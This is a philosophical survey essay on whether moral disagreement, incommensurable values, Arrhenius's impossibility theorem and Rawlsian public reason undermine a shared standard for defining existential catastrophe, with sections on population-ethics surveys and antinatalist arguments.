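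On the total view, the larger civilisation is always better. Average utilitarianism implies that the two are equally good, because average happiness is the same in both. Any mixture of the two views therefore ranks the larger civilisation higher, and can't explain the preference for one billion. The researchers told participants to assume no overcrowding or shortage of resources, but several still mentioned crowding in their comments. If that worry explains the preference, participants chose one billion because they expected crowding to make lives worse, rather than because they thought fewer happy people were better in themselves.

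Participants also traded population size against quality of life in ways that don't follow from any simple theory. On a scale where 100 is the greatest possible happiness, they preferred 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 people at 100. But they preferred 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at 50, although the billion would have 500,000 times as much total happiness.

Concern for the average led to stranger results when lives were unhappy. On average, participants thought a world of 1,000 people in the worst misery imaginable was worse than one that also contained 1,000 slightly less miserable people. But when asked about such additions in general terms, the same participants tended to call them bad. Caviola and colleagues found that 35% of those who considered unhappy lives favoured less total suffering in the general question but the better average in the concrete cases.

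People also differ in how they weigh suffering against happiness. In another experiment, participants considered mild happiness and mild unhappiness of equal intensity, and said what share of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence. The average answer was 62%, but the most common was 51%. Participants would therefore disagree about whether a world in which 55% of people were happy was better than no world. In Greaves's test, this difference could decide whether humanity's future has positive or negative value.

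The mean rating for the choice between one billion and 10 billion people was 3.71, close to the midpoint of 4, but individual answers varied widely. An earlier study by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues report, shows the division more clearly. Only 46% of its participants thought a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one. When the lives were bad, 69% thought the smaller population was better. Participants agreed more about limiting bad lives than about creating more good ones, and nobody could derive a shared value function for Greaves's test from answers like these.

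### Artificial minds as successors

Surveys about artificial intelligence (AI) provide indirect evidence on whether people would accept non-human successors. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) combined 3,500 responses from US surveys in 2021 and 2023. They found that 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning systems capable of feeling.

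Specialists are less decided. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on computer systems with conscious experience, found that opinions on a moratorium until 2040 on creating such systems were mixed but leaned slightly in favour.

People can support a ban for opposite reasons. One supporter may think a world without human beings would be worthless, however happy the machines were. Another may fear that people would mistreat sentient machines, which makes sense only if the machines' welfare matters. A third may welcome artificial successors eventually but think nobody yet knows how to create them safely. We therefore can't infer from support for a ban how people would judge the future in which conscious machines gradually replace humanity and live well.

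### Missing people and longer reflection

The samples in the studies of extinction and population size came mainly from online panels in the United States, Britain and China. They leave out Africa, South America and most of Asia, along with anyone who doesn't use the internet. The World Values Survey reaches many of these people, but its main dimensions concern religion, authority, security and political participation rather than humanity's distant future, and no survey can include future people.

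Surveys also mostly record what people think after a minute or two, so they are weak evidence about what people would agree on after reflection. A few experiments have tried to make participants think harder. Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think long and hard. Those told to think hard gave somewhat more weight to total welfare and less to average welfare, though for unhappy populations the difference was not always statistically significant.

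Schubert and colleagues found a similar pattern with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did better on the puzzles were more likely to share Parfit's view of extinction, and the researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people towards it. But high and low scorers may differ in many ways besides how carefully they think. The near-consensus among people focused on existential risk has the same weakness as evidence, since Parfit's view may have drawn them to the cause.

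Teaching people a method of reasoning had less effect. Coleman and colleagues gave some of their participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which included the example of a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but could kill thousands. The training didn't change the priority they gave to extinction risk, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12% to 5%.

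Academic philosophers have thought about these questions for much longer and remain divided. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a large poll of the profession, roughly a third favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes, roughly a third deontology, which starts from duties, and roughly a third virtue ethics, which starts from good character. The question was about ethics in general, so two philosophers could answer it differently and still agree on which futures are best.

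Reflection has produced some agreement among philosophers. According to Caviola and colleagues, most philosophers reject the idea that adding miserable people can improve a world by raising its average, although the survey participants tended to accept it. The total view, many bounded views and suffering-focused views are all compatible with rejecting that idea, but they lead to different classifications of permanent stagnation.

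## Objections from moral disagreement and plural values

Some philosophers doubt that a correct standard of value exists, because some moral disagreements persist after long reflection. People who believe in such a standard may still doubt that it could determine how large every loss is, that anyone can state it without denying something that seems obvious, or that governments would be entitled to impose it. These doubts lead to four objections, which apply to different senses of "shared goal".

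### Mackie's argument from relativity

The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that there were no moral facts. One of his reasons, set out in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), was the "argument from relativity". Applied to definitions of existential catastrophe, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral codes vary greatly between societies and periods, and between groups within one society.
2. The best explanation is that moral views reflect people's ways of life. It is less plausible that people perceive objective values and that most of them perceive these values badly.
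3. If ways of life explain our moral views, we have no good reason to believe in objective values.
4. A definition that refers to the correct value of the future therefore probably refers to nothing.

Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. Someone who grew up in an expanding industrial economy might similarly see permanent stagnation as a tragedy, while someone from a settled farming village might see nothing wrong with it. On Mackie's view, neither would have detected a fact about value.

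Mackie accepted that disagreement alone proves little, since scientists disagree too. But he thought scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, whereas people disagree about morality because they approve of the practices they already follow, such as monogamy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that this could be true whether or not moral facts exist. Mackie's explanation may remove one reason for believing in moral facts, but it doesn't show that there are none.

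The stronger conclusion requires a premise that connects truth with agreement. The philosopher David Wiggins supplied one when he wrote that a truth will "under favourable circumstances command convergence". Realists can accept this and reply that circumstances have seldom been favourable. Some disputes are only apparent, because two societies apply the same principle in different conditions. Others are factual, as when people disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about its effects. Self-interest also distorts moral judgement, since people resist conclusions that would put them in the wrong.

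These explanations cover only part of the disagreement about humanity's future. People disagree about facts, such as whether a stagnant civilisation could ever recover. But better forecasts would not have settled the dispute over guaranteed stagnation, which the total view and the bounded view classified differently using the same probabilities. Self-interest may explain why people resist paying to prevent catastrophes, but it poorly explains disagreement about whether distant galaxies should contain people, because nobody now alive will gain much from either answer.

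Philosophers call a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist even in ideal conditions for inquiry. The best evidence for such disagreements comes from cases that the usual explanations, such as ignorance of facts, don't seem to fit. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett found that white Southerners in the United States were more tolerant of violent responses to insults than white Northerners. They traced the difference to a culture of honour among herders, whose reputation for violence protected their cattle from thieves. The philosopher John Doris and his colleagues tentatively argue that ignorance of facts does not explain this disagreement. Critics answer that neither group may have examined its views systematically, and there is no agreed test for whether a person has reflected enough.

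Realists can also give a simpler reply: truth doesn't require agreement, as the prime factor example showed. If two people disagree about the value of a stagnant world, one of them may be wrong, however long they argue.

This reply defends the existence of a correct goal against Mackie's argument, but it doesn't show what that goal is. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that a belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than to think you are. If she is right, one axiology may be true without any of its supporters knowing it. Her principle matters most where informed opinion is fairly evenly divided. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it doesn't undermine beliefs that almost everyone holds, such as that pain is bad. Other philosophers reject the principle and think people can reasonably keep their beliefs when their equals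 disagree.

Suppose two governments sign a treaty banning any policy that would destroy most of the correct value of humanity's future. One then proposes an irreversible agreement to end dangerous research and space travel. A government with the total view will call this a clear breach, while one with the bounded view may call it the best way to honour the treaty. Both may mean the same thing by "correct value", and one may be right, but a court would have no accepted way to find out which.

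A definition of existential risk that refers to correct value can be meaningful, but people who disagree about what is valuable cannot use it as a common test. If Mackie is right, no correct goal exists, but people might still share a goal, either one they already have or one they would adopt on reflection.

### Values without a common measure

In his lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that human beings pursue many ultimate ends, such as liberty and equality, and that these ends can conflict even in principle. If so, no possible future fully realises every good, and choosing one good can mean permanently losing another. This is a reason to doubt that the correct standard would assign a value to every future, as a realist might hope.

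Some of the proposed goods are not forms of well-being at all. Raval (2023), in *An Axiology of Aesthetics for Existential Risk*, argues that when we ask what makes the world worth preserving, we find an aesthetic conception of the good instead of a utilitarian one. Someone who accepted both kinds of value would have to decide how much beauty could make up for a loss of happiness. The objection is that this question may have no answer:

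1. Futures can be good in fundamentally different ways.
2. Sometimes one future is neither better nor worse than another, and the two are not equally good either.
3. A definition based on the fraction of value lost requires a numerical comparison between futures.
4. For some events, therefore, that fraction has no definite size.

The second premise is the surprising one. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) defends it with the small-improvement argument. One of its examples compares a career in accounting with one in skydiving, but the argument also works for futures.

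In one possible future, the Academy, people have answered almost every scientific question but live mostly alone. In another, the Commons, they know little more than we do but live in close and loyal communities. Suppose that after careful thought, neither seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal in value, any improvement to the Academy, such as proving one more interesting theorem, would make it better than the Commons. Yet one theorem doesn't seem enough to settle the choice between knowledge and community. If it isn't, the original futures were not equally good.

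In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not of equal value. He used "incomparable" to mean the same thing. For him, the mark of incommensurability was that we can typically improve one option without making it better than the other.

A sceptic can say that one future is better and we just don't know which. This is hard to rule out for whole civilisations, which nobody has experienced, but it is less plausible for someone comparing two drinks they have just tasted. The philosopher John Broome instead argues that such cases involve vagueness. It may be indeterminate whether the Academy is better than the Commons, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald. On his view, the argument would not reveal a new relation between values, but the percentage of value lost would still be indefinite.

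An invented example shows how this affects definitions of existential catastrophe. Suppose that knowledge and community are each scored out of 100 (the improved Academy slightly exceeds 100), and that the correct standard allows any weight on knowledge from 30% to 70%, with the rest on community. No weight in this range is more correct than another. Unless something goes wrong, humanity is certain to reach a future that scores 100 on both. Extinction has a value of 0.

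| Future | Knowledge | Community | Value with 30% weight on knowledge | Value with 70% weight on knowledge | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods in full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Academy | 100 | 20 | 44 | 76 | 24–56% |
| Improved Academy | 105 | 20 | 45.5 | 79.5 | 20.5–54.5% |
| Commons | 20 | 100 | 76 | 44 | 24–56% |
| Dictatorship | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 95% |

The Academy is better than the Commons on some permissible weightings and worse on others, and so is the improved Academy. If an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than half the value of the future, the standard doesn't determine whether an event that guaranteed the Academy would qualify. Even a person who knew everything about value would find no single percentage to use in Greaves's test, so the problem is not ignorance of the weights.

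The best reply is that we can still rank very large losses. With the threshold at 90%, the dictatorship is clearly a catastrophe because it destroys 95% of the value on every permissible weighting, while the Academy and the Commons are clearly not catastrophes. A definition could count an event as an existential catastrophe only if it meets the threshold on all permissible weightings, and leave the others unclassified. Greaves considers some vagueness in the threshold desirable because the concept is vague, and a defender could say the same about the weights.

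The strength of this reply depends on the range of permissible weights. If weights could range from 0% to 100%, an event that guaranteed the Academy would destroy between 0% and 80% of the future's value, depending on the weights. Even the narrower range leaves mixed cases unresolved. A technologically advanced tyranny that scored 100 on knowledge and 0 on community would lose between 30% and 70% of the future's value. This case resembles the dictatorship that caused difficulty for Bostrom's definition, and learning more about the regime would not narrow this range.

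Chang herself does not conclude that the Academy and the Commons are incomparable. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, alongside "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Two items on a par are comparable even though none of the usual three relations holds between them. In *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, Carlson tries to define parity precisely using only "better than", so that anyone who understands that relation can understand parity.

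Chang argues for comparability through a chain of small changes. The chain starts with a miserable version of the Commons, a few villages whose inhabitants barely tolerate one another. The Academy is clearly better than these villages, so the two are comparable. Community life in the villages then improves a little at a time until they become the Commons. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. If she is right, the Academy and the Commons are comparable, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, they must be on a par.

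Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chain in Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". A similar argument would show that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. *Parity and Comparability* also disputes this part of Chang's argument.

If the Academy and the Commons are on a par, we have compared them and can conclude that an event that replaced one with the other was not a catastrophe, whereas if they are incomparable, there may be no answer to whether the replacement was acceptable. Neither relation gives an exact percentage.

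The objection therefore weakens the idea of a correct goal, though it is compatible with one existing. It also weakens the idea of a goal that everyone would share after reflection. Everyone might agree on reflection that the Academy and the Commons are on a par, and their shared standard then couldn't be used to measure every loss.

### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Caring only about well-being avoids plural values, but it doesn't produce an uncontested standard either. Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, considers axiologies that rank populations solely by how well off their members are. He presents six demands on such an axiology that all seem very plausible, and proves that no axiology can meet all six. Everyone must therefore reject at least one plausible demand, and people who reject different ones will have different standards.

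Three of the demands are principles to satisfy:

- Dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Addition: if it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing population, it is at least as bad to add more people who are worse off still.
- Minimal non-extreme priority: for some number of people, adding that many with excellent lives and one with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding equally many people in total whose lives are barely worth living.

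The other three are conclusions to avoid:

- The Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit named: however many people have excellent lives, a sufficiently large population with lives barely worth living would be better.
- The Sadistic Conclusion: it can be better to add people with bad lives than to add people with good ones.
- The Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion: an unequal population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size with a higher average.

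Each of the familiar theories fails in some cases. Average utilitarianism, for example, implies that adding an unhappy person can be better than adding people with positive welfare. If one person exists with a welfare of 100, adding two people with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers it only to 49.5.

| Theory | Demand it violates |
|---|---|
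| Total view | Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion |
| Average utilitarianism | Avoid the Sadistic Conclusion |
| Critical-level view, which counts only welfare above a fixed positive level and subtracts any shortfall | Avoid the Sadistic Conclusion |
| Maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member | Minimal non-extreme priority |
| Theodore Sider's principle GV, which gives most weight to the highest and lowest lives | Avoid the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |

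On the bounded view, V = f(W), value still rises whenever total well-being W does. This view therefore ranks populations in the same order as the total view, and both imply the Repugnant Conclusion. They differ only over gambles and the size of losses. A suffering-focused view on which no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering violates minimal non-extreme priority, as maximin does.

The proof follows a chain of populations. Let levels 1 to 4 all be barely worth living, with 4 the highest.

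1. Start with a huge population in which everyone is at level 2. It is at least as good as a population of the same size that contains some very happy people and a crowd at level 1, with an average below level 2. Otherwise the Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion would follow.
2. That mixed population is at least as good as one with the same very happy people and a single slightly unhappy person in place of the crowd. Otherwise the Sadistic Conclusion would follow.
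3. By minimal non-extreme priority, this is at least as good as a population that keeps only some of the very happy people and has people at level 4 in place of the others and the unhappy person.
4. This in turn is at least as good as the remaining very happy people together with a larger crowd at level 3.
5. The final population is the same size as the first, and everyone in it is at level 3 or above. By dominance, it is better than the first.

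The first population would then be at least as good as a population that is better than it, which is impossible.

The fourth step needs a further argument. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, Arrhenius chooses the remaining very happy group so that no population with lives barely worth living is better than it. A population in which everyone is at level 4 is therefore no better than this group. If that population is as large as the happy group and the level-3 crowd combined, and the average of the combination is below level 4, then it is at least as good as the combination. Adding the level-3 crowd to the happy group is therefore no improvement. If adding the smaller group at level 4 is bad, then by the addition principle adding the level-3 crowd is at least as bad. If it is not bad, then it is at least as good as adding the crowd, because adding the crowd is no improvement.

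This reasoning moves from "not better" to "at least as good", which is valid only if every two populations are comparable. The inference could therefore fail if some populations are on a par. In *How to Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang uses parity against a related argument by Parfit, in which a population repeatedly grows while each life gets slightly worse. Hedden likewise argues that several influential arguments in population ethics fail if some options are on a par, because they rely on treating "not worse" as equivalent to "at least as good".

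Arrhenius doubts that treating some populations as incomparable is a good way for someone who cares only about well-being to avoid the conflict among the six demands. If we can compare one person's welfare with another's, it is unclear why a population with excellent lives would be incomparable with one whose members' lives are barely worth living. Adding other values, such as liberty, doesn't help much either, because the conflict returns when we restrict the demands to populations that are equally good in all other respects.

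A later theorem, in Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), does not assume that all populations are comparable. It uses five different conditions, which no longer require avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion. One of them instead rules out a worse implication of the total view, that a population of people in torment and enough people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than one in which everyone has an excellent life. Some philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion may be unwilling to accept this implication. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius* gives shorter proofs of Arrhenius's series of theorems and corrects an apparent problem in one of them.

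The usual way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to compare different people's welfare. This does not avoid Arrhenius's later theorem, which holds even with complete information about everyone's welfare on a common scale.

He concludes that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent and that no moral theory seems capable of justification. The first claim follows if we hold all the beliefs. The second is harder to defend, because an inconsistency is also a reason to give up the least secure belief and keep the others. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) recommends some flexibility of this kind. The 29 scholars who wrote it, including Greaves, Ord and MacAskill, agree that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. This keeps the total view available without requiring anyone to adopt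 it.

Another response is to drop the assumption that "at least as good as" is transitive, so that a ranking can be circular, like the majority's preferences among the three voting groups. This would block the proof, but it would not help a definition based on expected value much, because such a definition needs a value function. Arrhenius adds that the paradox reappears if we ask what people ought to choose, because every available action can then turn out to be forbidden.

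*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* offers a more practical reply. The axiologies might all recommend the same climate policy, so the paradoxes would not affect that decision. The same could be true of some existential risks, but isn't true of all of them. If a permanently stagnant Earth would have the same average welfare as an expanding civilisation, average utilitarians would see no loss in stagnation, while total utilitarians would see an enormous one.

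The theorem is mainly a problem for a reflective shared goal. People who reason carefully from beliefs they hold in common will reach a contradiction, and they can then resolve it differently without making a logical mistake. A correct goal could still exist, but if it concerns only well-being, it must conflict with something that most people find hard to deny.

### Rawls on legitimate policy

Suppose the total view is true and a few philosophers have a proof that convinces them. A world government adopts their conclusion and taxes everyone heavily to settle other galaxies, on the grounds that remaining on Earth would be an existential catastrophe. Many citizens understand the proof but reject one of its premises. They can object to the policy without claiming that the total view is false.

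John Rawls developed the best-known version of this objection in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He was writing about a constitutional democracy whose citizens are free and equal, and he did not discuss existential risk. Applied to the present subject, his argument is:

1. A government may use coercion on fundamental matters only if it can justify doing so by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept.
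2. Reasonable people who think freely will continue to disagree about what ultimately makes life good.
3. No full account of the good is therefore a legitimate basis for coercion on fundamental matters, even if the account is true.
4. Nor is a definition of existential catastrophe that depends on such an account.

The first premise is a form of the view known as public reason. The second is what Rawls called the fact of reasonable pluralism. In his technical sense, reasonable citizens are willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them if others do, so a would-be dictator has no veto over policies that stop him. Reasonable citizens also accept the burdens of judgement, Rawls's term for the reasons honest and competent people reach different conclusions.

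Several of these burdens apply especially strongly to the distant future. The evidence is complex and conflicting, and people who agree on which considerations are relevant can still weigh them differently. Concepts such as "flourishing" are vague in hard cases. People's judgements also depend on their whole experience of life, which varies widely in any large modern society. Rawls, drawing on Berlin, added that no set of institutions has room for every value.

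Rawls's objection is about what citizens owe one another when they share power. Mackie used disagreement to argue that there are no moral facts, whereas Rawls set aside the question of whether people's deepest convictions are true. On his view, a correct goal could exist, but its correctness alone would not entitle anyone to enforce it.

Rawls thought policy could be legitimate without a shared goal. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because faith must be voluntary, a utilitarian because persecution causes misery, and a Kantian because persecution violates autonomy. Such a consensus is more stable than a truce, which each side will break once it is strong enough to win. But the three still disagree about what life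 is for, so their consensus does not give them the actual shared goal that definitions of existential catastrophe seemed to need.

A government may be able to justify many policies against existential risk without taking a view on the value of future generations. It can ban work on engineered viruses because they would kill its citizens. Even a citizen who thought the world would be better without people, but opposed killing them, could accept that reason. However, it doesn't cover every catastrophe on the usual lists. If everyone freely stopped having children, the government would have no killing to prevent, and would need some view about the value of future generations to justify interfering.

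The objection is also narrower than it first appears. Rawls applied the requirement of public reason to constitutional essentials and basic justice. He allowed citizens to vote on other matters, such as preserving wilderness or funding museums, according to their wider values. A philosopher who uses the total view to define existential catastrophe in a journal article coerces nobody, and a modest research grant might resemble funding for a museum. But the requirement would apply to permanent worldwide surveillance, because it would affect everyone's basic liberties.

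Perfectionists reject the requirement, because they believe that governments may promote what is really valuable even if some reasonable citizens disagree. Raz, one of the most influential perfectionists, argued that Rawls could not recommend a conception of justice while declining to say that it was true. Raz thought that the reason to obey a principle has to be that it is correct, or at least that some correct consideration supports it. His perfectionism need not force a single way of life on anyone. He believed that many incompatible ways of life are good, and that governments should support personal autonomy by making a range of worthwhile options available.

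Perfectionists also point out that reasonable people disagree about justice. Citizens who accept fair cooperation may still differ over how much the present generation should sacrifice for later ones. If governments may not act on the total view because reasonable people disagree about it, then it seems they may not act on any theory of what we owe the future that is disputed in the same way. The same reasoning might even rule out the requirement of public reason, since perfectionists reject it and are not obviously unreasonable.

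Jonathan Quong, a defender of Rawls, replies that people who disagree about justice can still argue from shared ideals of freedom, equality and fairness, whereas people who disagree about the good may have no such common ground. This plausibly describes many disputes over taxation or civil liberties. It is less clearly true of disputes about people who do not yet exist, since citizens can disagree about whether fairness to possible people even makes sense.

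Decisions about the long-term future create a further difficulty for Rawls. People with different religions can live in the same country, but they can't both fill a galaxy with people and leave it untouched. A government favours those who want expansion if it allows private groups to launch self-copying spacecraft, and those who want an empty sky if it forbids the launches. A follower of Rawls can answer that a policy needs a neutral justification, even though its effects can't be neutral. A ban on launches could rest on the principle that no group should make an irreversible choice for everyone, which doesn't depend on whether galaxies are better full or empty.

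## Whether different moral views agree on what to avoid

Several philosophers argue that nearly every moral view condemns existential catastrophe, so humanity doesn't need a common goal to agree on what to avoid. Perhaps people can oppose the same catastrophes for different reasons, just as they can support the same laws for different reasons in Rawls's overlapping consensus.

People who agree that human extinction would be bad may still disagree about how much priority its prevention deserves and which other outcomes would be about as bad. Agreement that extinction is bad may be enough to support a ban on engineered viruses, but setting a budget for preventing extinction also requires agreement about priorities. A definition of existential risk that covers permanent dictatorship or stagnation requires agreement about how bad some futures would be even if humanity survives.

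### Reasons from different moral traditions

Although his main argument is utilitarian, Bostrom surveyed other outlooks in 2013. He thought Adams's shared human project gave us a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophe. It would also frustrate many strong preferences, which matters to anyone who thinks the good consists in people getting what they want. Those who think informed democratic deliberation should determine policy would favour prevention if, as Bostrom expected, most people came to favour it after discussion. He also suggested that we may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us, and that a religious believer might expect God to object if we smashed "His masterpiece".

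Bostrom also argued that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too.

Ord gives five moral foundations for the same concern in *The Precipice*:

- The present: a catastrophe could kill billions of people now alive.
- The future: it would destroy what later generations could have been and achieved.
- The past: it would break a partnership in which each generation inherits from its ancestors and passes the inheritance on.
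- Character: a civilisation that gambles with its survival lacks virtues such as prudence and patience.
- Cosmic significance: if we are alone in the universe, extinction would remove the only beings able to understand it and to act for moral reasons.

*The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024) draws a further reason from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who derived a duty to keep humanity in existence from the nature of responsibility, without claiming that we should create happy people.

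Anyone who accepts one of these reasons has some reason to prevent extinction. But several apply only if the future would otherwise be good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it*, points out that people want humanity to continue only if life wouldn't be too miserable. Past generations presumably also hoped their descendants would live well, so a duty to those generations wouldn't forbid ending humanity if the alternative were universal misery.

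The argument from genocide has a different limit. It condemns killing, so it doesn't apply if everyone freely stops having children.

Religious reasons can also count for or against avoiding a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that a believer might consider an apocalypse good on balance if God brought it about as a just punishment. He adds that this gives believers no reason to neglect other dangers, since humans could hardly thwart God.

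### Whether every plausible theory agrees

In *Moral Agreement on Saving the World*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog, the philosopher Theron Pummer makes the bolder claim that all minimally plausible moral views give us strong reasons to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out intelligent life on Earth. For consequentialists, the reason is the enormous number of people who could live in the future.

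Other theories add duties or virtues, but Pummer argues that they must also give some weight to outcomes. He quotes Rawls's remark that a doctrine which ignored consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". Even people who care only about those alive today have a strong reason to prevent extinction, especially if technology could greatly extend lives.

Pummer extends the argument to egoists, who each aim only at their own good. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what makes our lives go well depends on the assumption that other people will live after us. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in her work if the world were going to end shortly after her death. If Scheffler is right, egoists have a reason to want humanity to survive. But even if people would find their lives less worthwhile in that situation, it is a further question whether they *should*.

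The reference to Rawls is not enough to support Pummer's argument. A theory can give weight to consequences but count only what happens to people who exist, in which case it is no loss if happy lives never begin. Da Silva argues that extinction isn't necessarily bad even on most plausible consequentialist theories, because large enough gains to the present generation could compensate for the lost happiness. This possibility would rarely matter on the total view, though. If extinction prevented 10^16 good lives, each of the eight billion people now alive would have to gain as much happiness as 1.25 million good lives contain.

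Pummer's conclusion also depends on which theories he counts as plausible. He excludes purely pleasure-seeking egoism and regards views that give much greater weight to suffering than to happiness as "fairly implausible", though not crazy. He assumes that future lives would probably be good. A pessimist could therefore accept that all plausible theories would agree if that were true, but deny that they agree about the actual future.

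### Survival as a means to other ends

Leech (2018), in *Existential risk as common cause*, argues that people can have reason to prevent extinction even if they disagree about what is good. Someone who thinks art is the only thing that makes life worthwhile has a reason to prevent extinction, because it would end all experience of art. The same reasoning applies to friendship, knowledge, justice and almost anything else that people value for its own sake.

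Leech borrows a long list of such values, including obedience, punishment and racism. A racist who wants his group to rule the world could therefore cooperate with an egalitarian to stop an asteroid, without sharing any idea of a good future.

A commenter on Leech's post made the reverse argument that extinction would end suffering, cruelty and injustice, so anyone who wants to eliminate these evils has a reason to welcome it. Leech replied that almost everyone has some positive value, but the commenter thought that even more people share the negative ones. Most people have both, so they can't judge extinction only by the good things it would prevent. They also have to compare how much good and how much bad the future is likely to contain.

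Leech lists many people who could reject his argument, including:

- egoists, and people who think duties to those close to them outweigh duties to any number of strangers
- nihilists, who think that nothing is morally good or bad
- people who think life, or humanity's effect on the world, is bad overall
- people who don't think moral decisions should depend on probabilities or expected value
- people whose ethics requires them to honour a value rather than promote it

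The last exemption could apply to many ordinary people. A person honours honesty by telling the truth and promotes it by bringing about more truth-telling. Someone who only honours honesty has no duty to ensure that honest people exist in a thousand years. Pummer thinks every plausible theory requires some promotion, but Leech doubts that a theory based on honouring can include it without becoming a disguised utilitarianism. A middle position seems possible, since someone could have a limited duty to help others without having to maximise anything.

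### Whether the timing of extinction matters

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, says that surely only a few theorists consider human extinction good. More theorists deny that extinction would be bad in the way utilitarians suppose.

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that, from an impersonal point of view, it doesn't matter exactly when humanity disappears. He rejects appeals to a grand narrative of human history that ought to continue. People can still reasonably want successors who will remember them and value their work, just as they want to leave children behind. But these reasons are personal, and the prospect of serious harm to those successors can override them.

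Lenman can therefore oppose an engineered virus next year, but his view gives no impersonal reason to prefer a human future of a billion years to one of a million. A total utilitarian will answer that the longer future contains far more happiness, but this assumes that additional generations make the world better, which Lenman doesn't accept.

Handfield, in *A good exit*, also thinks the main reasons to prolong our species come from people's attachments and projects, specifically those of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons as well, but he expects them eventually to favour hastening the end. The last generations could then have to choose between their attachments and what is impartially best.

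### Arguments for ending procreation

The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is a harm whenever the life contains any suffering. His argument relies on an asymmetry, in which the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If a couple decide not to have a child, they avoid the child's pains, which is good, and nobody is deprived of the child's pleasures. By this reasoning, non-existence has an advantage over every ordinary life, and life has no advantage over non-existence.

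Benatar distinguishes lives worth starting from lives worth continuing. He can therefore oppose killing people who already exist while favouring an end to births.

Sauchelli (2025), in *Axiological pessimism, procreation and collective responsibility*, rejects Benatar's asymmetry because of a case he calls Antony. Antony would live blissfully until the end of the universe, apart from one mild headache on his eighteenth birthday, and his existence would harm nobody. Benatar's view implies that this life isn't worth starting, which Sauchelli finds implausible.

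He then constructs a different argument for ending procreation. Some events, which he calls supreme evils, are so terrible that no amount of the goods now available to humanity can compensate for them. His examples include the Holocaust and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the 1930s. Supreme evils add up, so another would worsen a history that is already bad overall. If humanity continues, it will almost certainly commit more. We therefore have a collective duty to stop human procreation, provided we can do so without causing further supreme evils.

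Sauchelli presents what he considers one of the best cases for ending humanity, though he says in a footnote that he doesn't believe we should. The case depends heavily on his claim that no quantity of ordinary goods can outweigh an atrocity. If enough good lives could outweigh an atrocity, the near-certainty of future atrocities wouldn't by itself make humanity's future bad. He also mentions only the goods now available, which leaves open whether future people might discover goods that could compensate for atrocities.

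*Pessimism and procreation* (2023) defends having children even if pessimism is true. We can often know that the people we create will approve of having been created, and respect for their attitudes can make creating them permissible. Sauchelli replies that approval may not be enough. Stalin's approval of his own existence, for example, wouldn't remove the reasons against creating him.

Not all opponents of procreation accept human extinction. In *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity's Cosmic Significance*, Lo Sapio (2024) considers procreation generally wrong but would allow people to have children in narrow circumstances to prevent extinction, because our disappearance might be catastrophic from a cosmic perspective. This reason resembles the last of Ord's foundations.

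### Suffering and risk

Suffering-focused views give a different reason to doubt that extinction would be bad. On these views, relieving suffering is more urgent than creating happy lives, because people who never exist don't need happiness. If humanity expands, it could also spread suffering, including that of animals. Pettigrew notes that over the past few centuries the average human became much better off, while the average farm animal became much worse off and the number of farm animals grew. Human progress can therefore increase the suffering of other animals, though this doesn't show that the future will be bad overall.

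These views don't usually recommend killing everyone, since a violent extinction would cause enormous suffering. Their supporters may instead try to prevent futures with astronomical suffering, and may find many allies among people who consider extinction terrible.

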